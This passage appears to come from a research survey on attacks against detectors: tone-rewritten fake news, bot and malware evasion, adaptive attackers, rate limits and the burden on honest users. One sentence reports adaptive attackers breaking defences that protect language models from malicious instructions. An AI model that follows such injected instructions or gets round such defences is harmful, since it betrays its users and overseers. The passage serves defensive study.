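For fake news, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026), in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, changed the emotional tone of articles and told the rewriting model to keep the facts. In one test they made real articles negative and fake ones positive. In another they made every article neutral. Their defence, AdSent, trains a detector on neutral rewrites and also rewrites each incoming article in a neutral tone before judging it. They compared it with SheepDog, a 2024 detector that trained on articles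 in several rewritten styles, and with RoBERTa, a standard language model trained on the original articles. These are the F1 scores for stories checked by PolitiFact:

| Detector | Original articles | Tone reversed | All neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.81 | 0.60 | not reported |
| SheepDog | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| AdSent | 0.90 | not reported | 0.88 |

Tahmasebi and colleagues conclude that robustness to changes of style carries over only partly to changes of tone. This is fair for F1, but the test rewrote genuine articles in a neutral tone as well as fake ones, and an attacker has no reason to rewrite genuine articles. SheepDog caught 44 of the 45 rewritten fakes, while AdSent caught 38. SheepDog scored lower because it flagged 31% of the rewritten genuine articles. On celebrity news from GossipCop, it flagged 93% of them. The result is therefore weak evidence that a neutral tone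 would get fakes past SheepDog, and better evidence that honest publishers who edit their copy with a language model might have their articles flagged.

Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, tested three small language models that had no special training in fake news. The models were 59–89% accurate on original articles but 31–41% accurate under the strongest attack, where guessing would score 50%. That attack made fake news read like a reputable newspaper and real news read like a tabloid, so an attacker who rewrites only fakes might do less damage.

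The models also remained confident when they were wrong, which is more worrying because a service that sends only uncertain cases to human reviewers would miss these errors. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* reports a similar result for a detector that could decline to choose a single answer. The detector usually declined after paraphrasing, but after a change of style it gave a single wrong answer 41% of the time on average, and 86% of the time for text from one of the models.

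Combining several language models may help detectors withstand attacks. In *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems*, Orenstein and Birman (2026) attacked bot detectors built on language models, using 1,000 bots and 1,000 genuine accounts from Twitter. The attacks reduced accuracy by up to 48%, while a combination of models with different defences kept it at about 86% but wrongly flagged about 13% of genuine accounts. They call their attacks adaptive, but they study only single attempts, not an attacker who keeps revising an account in response to the detector's verdicts.

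Attackers can also evade detectors by rewriting program code. *Defending FCG-Based Malware Detectors Against Metamorphic Android Variants via LLM-Powered Code Refactoring* (2026) cites a 2025 attack in which rewritten malware got past a learned detector in up to 91% of attempts. It proposes that defenders use the same kind of rewriting to produce more varied training data.

A detector can also ignore style and check the claim itself. In *Toward a Safer Web*, Aldahoul and Zaki (2025) compare each text with 20,950 headlines that fact-checkers had rated false or unproven. Software finds the headline closest in meaning, and a language model decides whether the text matches it. They report that this works on longer versions, translations and questions based on the headlines. The claim resembles a conserved feature, because a propagandist who wants people to believe it can't easily give it up.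 But the system can't recognise a new falsehood until somebody has checked it, and an article correcting a false claim might also match.

Wei and colleagues found defences in the misinformation literature against paraphrasing and changes of style and tone, but none aimed directly at personalised persuasion or at long campaigns by coordinated bots. Published defences mostly address predefined attacks on a single item, whereas an operator can change the item, the accounts and the timing together.

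### Testing by an attacker who knows the defence

Attackers adapt to a defence once it is in use, so a test should include someone who knows how the defence works and tries to defeat it. For AdSent, that person might look for false stories that remain convincing in a neutral tone.

Tong and colleagues tested their own idea this way, using an attack that exploited a flaw in how one detector read PDFs to hide the conserved features. A detector that relied only on those features had looked perfectly robust against EvadeML, but it stopped none of the new attacks. The detector retrained with conserved features stopped 98% of them, because it also used other evidence.

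*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that strong adaptive attackers fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences meant to protect language models from malicious instructions.

Certified defences are proven to hold within their stated limits, even when the attacker adapts. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), which studies printed patterns that fool image-recognition systems, found that adaptive attacks could get past many uncertified defences. Some held up because their complexity or randomness made it hard to compute an effective attack. This is weaker protection than a proof, since someone may find a better way to compute the attack, but like secret settings, it may still stop low-effort attackers.

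### Raising the attacker's costs

Limits on accounts don't depend on recognising malicious content, so attackers can't get around them by rewording their messages. Suppose a working account costs a spammer 50 cents and lasts a day. If it can send 100 messages in that time, each one costs half a cent. If new accounts can send only five, each message costs ten cents, and a campaign that earns two cents per message loses money. Spammers can get around the limit by taking over established accounts, so it works only if those are expensive to steal. Li and Vorobeychik mention theoretical studies of two related measures, charging for email delivery and testing whether the sender is human.

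Limits on forwarding reduce the reproduction number directly. In the earlier network, where one person in ten has twelve contacts and the rest have two, detectors had to catch 80% of copies to stop the spread. If nobody can forward an item to more than three people, each forward leads on average to 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8 more, instead of five. Catching 45% is then enough, and the limit affects only the people with twelve contacts. Unlike separate thresholds at each node, the cap does not depend on the item's content.

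WhatsApp said that limiting each forward to five chats reduced forwarding by 25% worldwide. In April 2020, it limited messages that had already been forwarded many times to one chat at a time, and later that month it reported a 70% drop in such messages. These are the company's own figures and cover messages of every kind, so they don't show how much harmful content the limits stopped. The limits also slow useful messages, such as flood warnings, as much as they slow rumours. Anyone can restart the forwarding count by copying the text into a new message.

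### The burden on honest users

Making a detector harder to game can also make it harder for honest people to get the right verdict. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines social burden as the average cost that deserving people would have to incur to be accepted, whether or not they incur it.

In the school example from Hardt and colleagues, a deserving family with 120 books has no burden at a cutoff of 100, but needs 30 more books at a cutoff of 150. Milli and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions about costs, any gain in accuracy over the cutoff that ignores gaming increases the burden on deserving people. The most accurate cutoff, the Stackelberg solution, imposes the most burden of any cutoff worth considering. The burden can also fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and the gap widens as the institution becomes more accurate.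 They illustrate this with US credit scores.

The recommended cutoff is between the two extremes. With a cutoff of 125 books, the family with 120 needs only five more, but families with as few as 76 can now buy enough to qualify.

The conflict may be avoidable. The theorem compares only detectors that use the same features. A school that found a better sign of ability than books might make fewer mistakes and ask less of deserving families, and a mail service could benefit similarly from evidence that spammers can't easily change. Social burden also leaves out what honest people gain from a stricter rule. Most email users both send and receive, so they may accept some inconvenience as senders in return for receiving less fraud. This argument is stronger when malicious messages spread, but it doesn't apply to a sender who bears most of the inconvenience.

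Language is one source of such inequality. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested three models in four languages. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 2.4% of legitimate emails in English, 17.1% in Chinese, 24.7% in Hindi and 30.6% in Bangla. GPT-4o's rate rose only from 10.0% in English to 14.1% in Chinese and Hindi, so a large gap isn't inevitable. A service that tested only in English would have preferred Claude Sonnet 4 and wrongly flagged many more legitimate emails from people writing in Bangla.

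### How the defences compare

For malware, retraining with conserved features has the best experimental support, because the retrained detectors withstood attacks they had not been trained on. No defence against rewritten text has comparable evidence. Limits on accounts and forwards are a useful addition for items that spread by forwarding, because they still work when the detector fails.

| Defence | Attacker it assumes | Evidence | Main drawback |
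|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on evasive examples | Uses attacks like the simulated ones | Stopped 96–98% of one PDF attack, but often none of another | Needs new examples for each kind of attack |
| Retraining with conserved features | Must keep certain features | Stopped 87–100% of the same PDF attack and all MalGAN attempts | Somebody must find the features, and attackers may change their methods |
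| Certified robustness | Makes only a limited number of changes | Mathematical proof | Says little about paraphrases |
| Neutral rewriting (AdSent) | Changes tone or style but keeps the claim | F1 of 0.88 on 90 neutral articles | Must rewrite every incoming article |
| Combined language models | Makes a single attempt | About 86% accuracy on 2,000 accounts | Flags about 13% of genuine accounts |
| Matching known false claims | Rewords a claim already checked | Reported success on translations and longer versions | Misses new claims |
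| Account and forwarding limits | Needs many accounts or forwards | WhatsApp's figures for forwarding, theory for accounts | Restricts honest users too |
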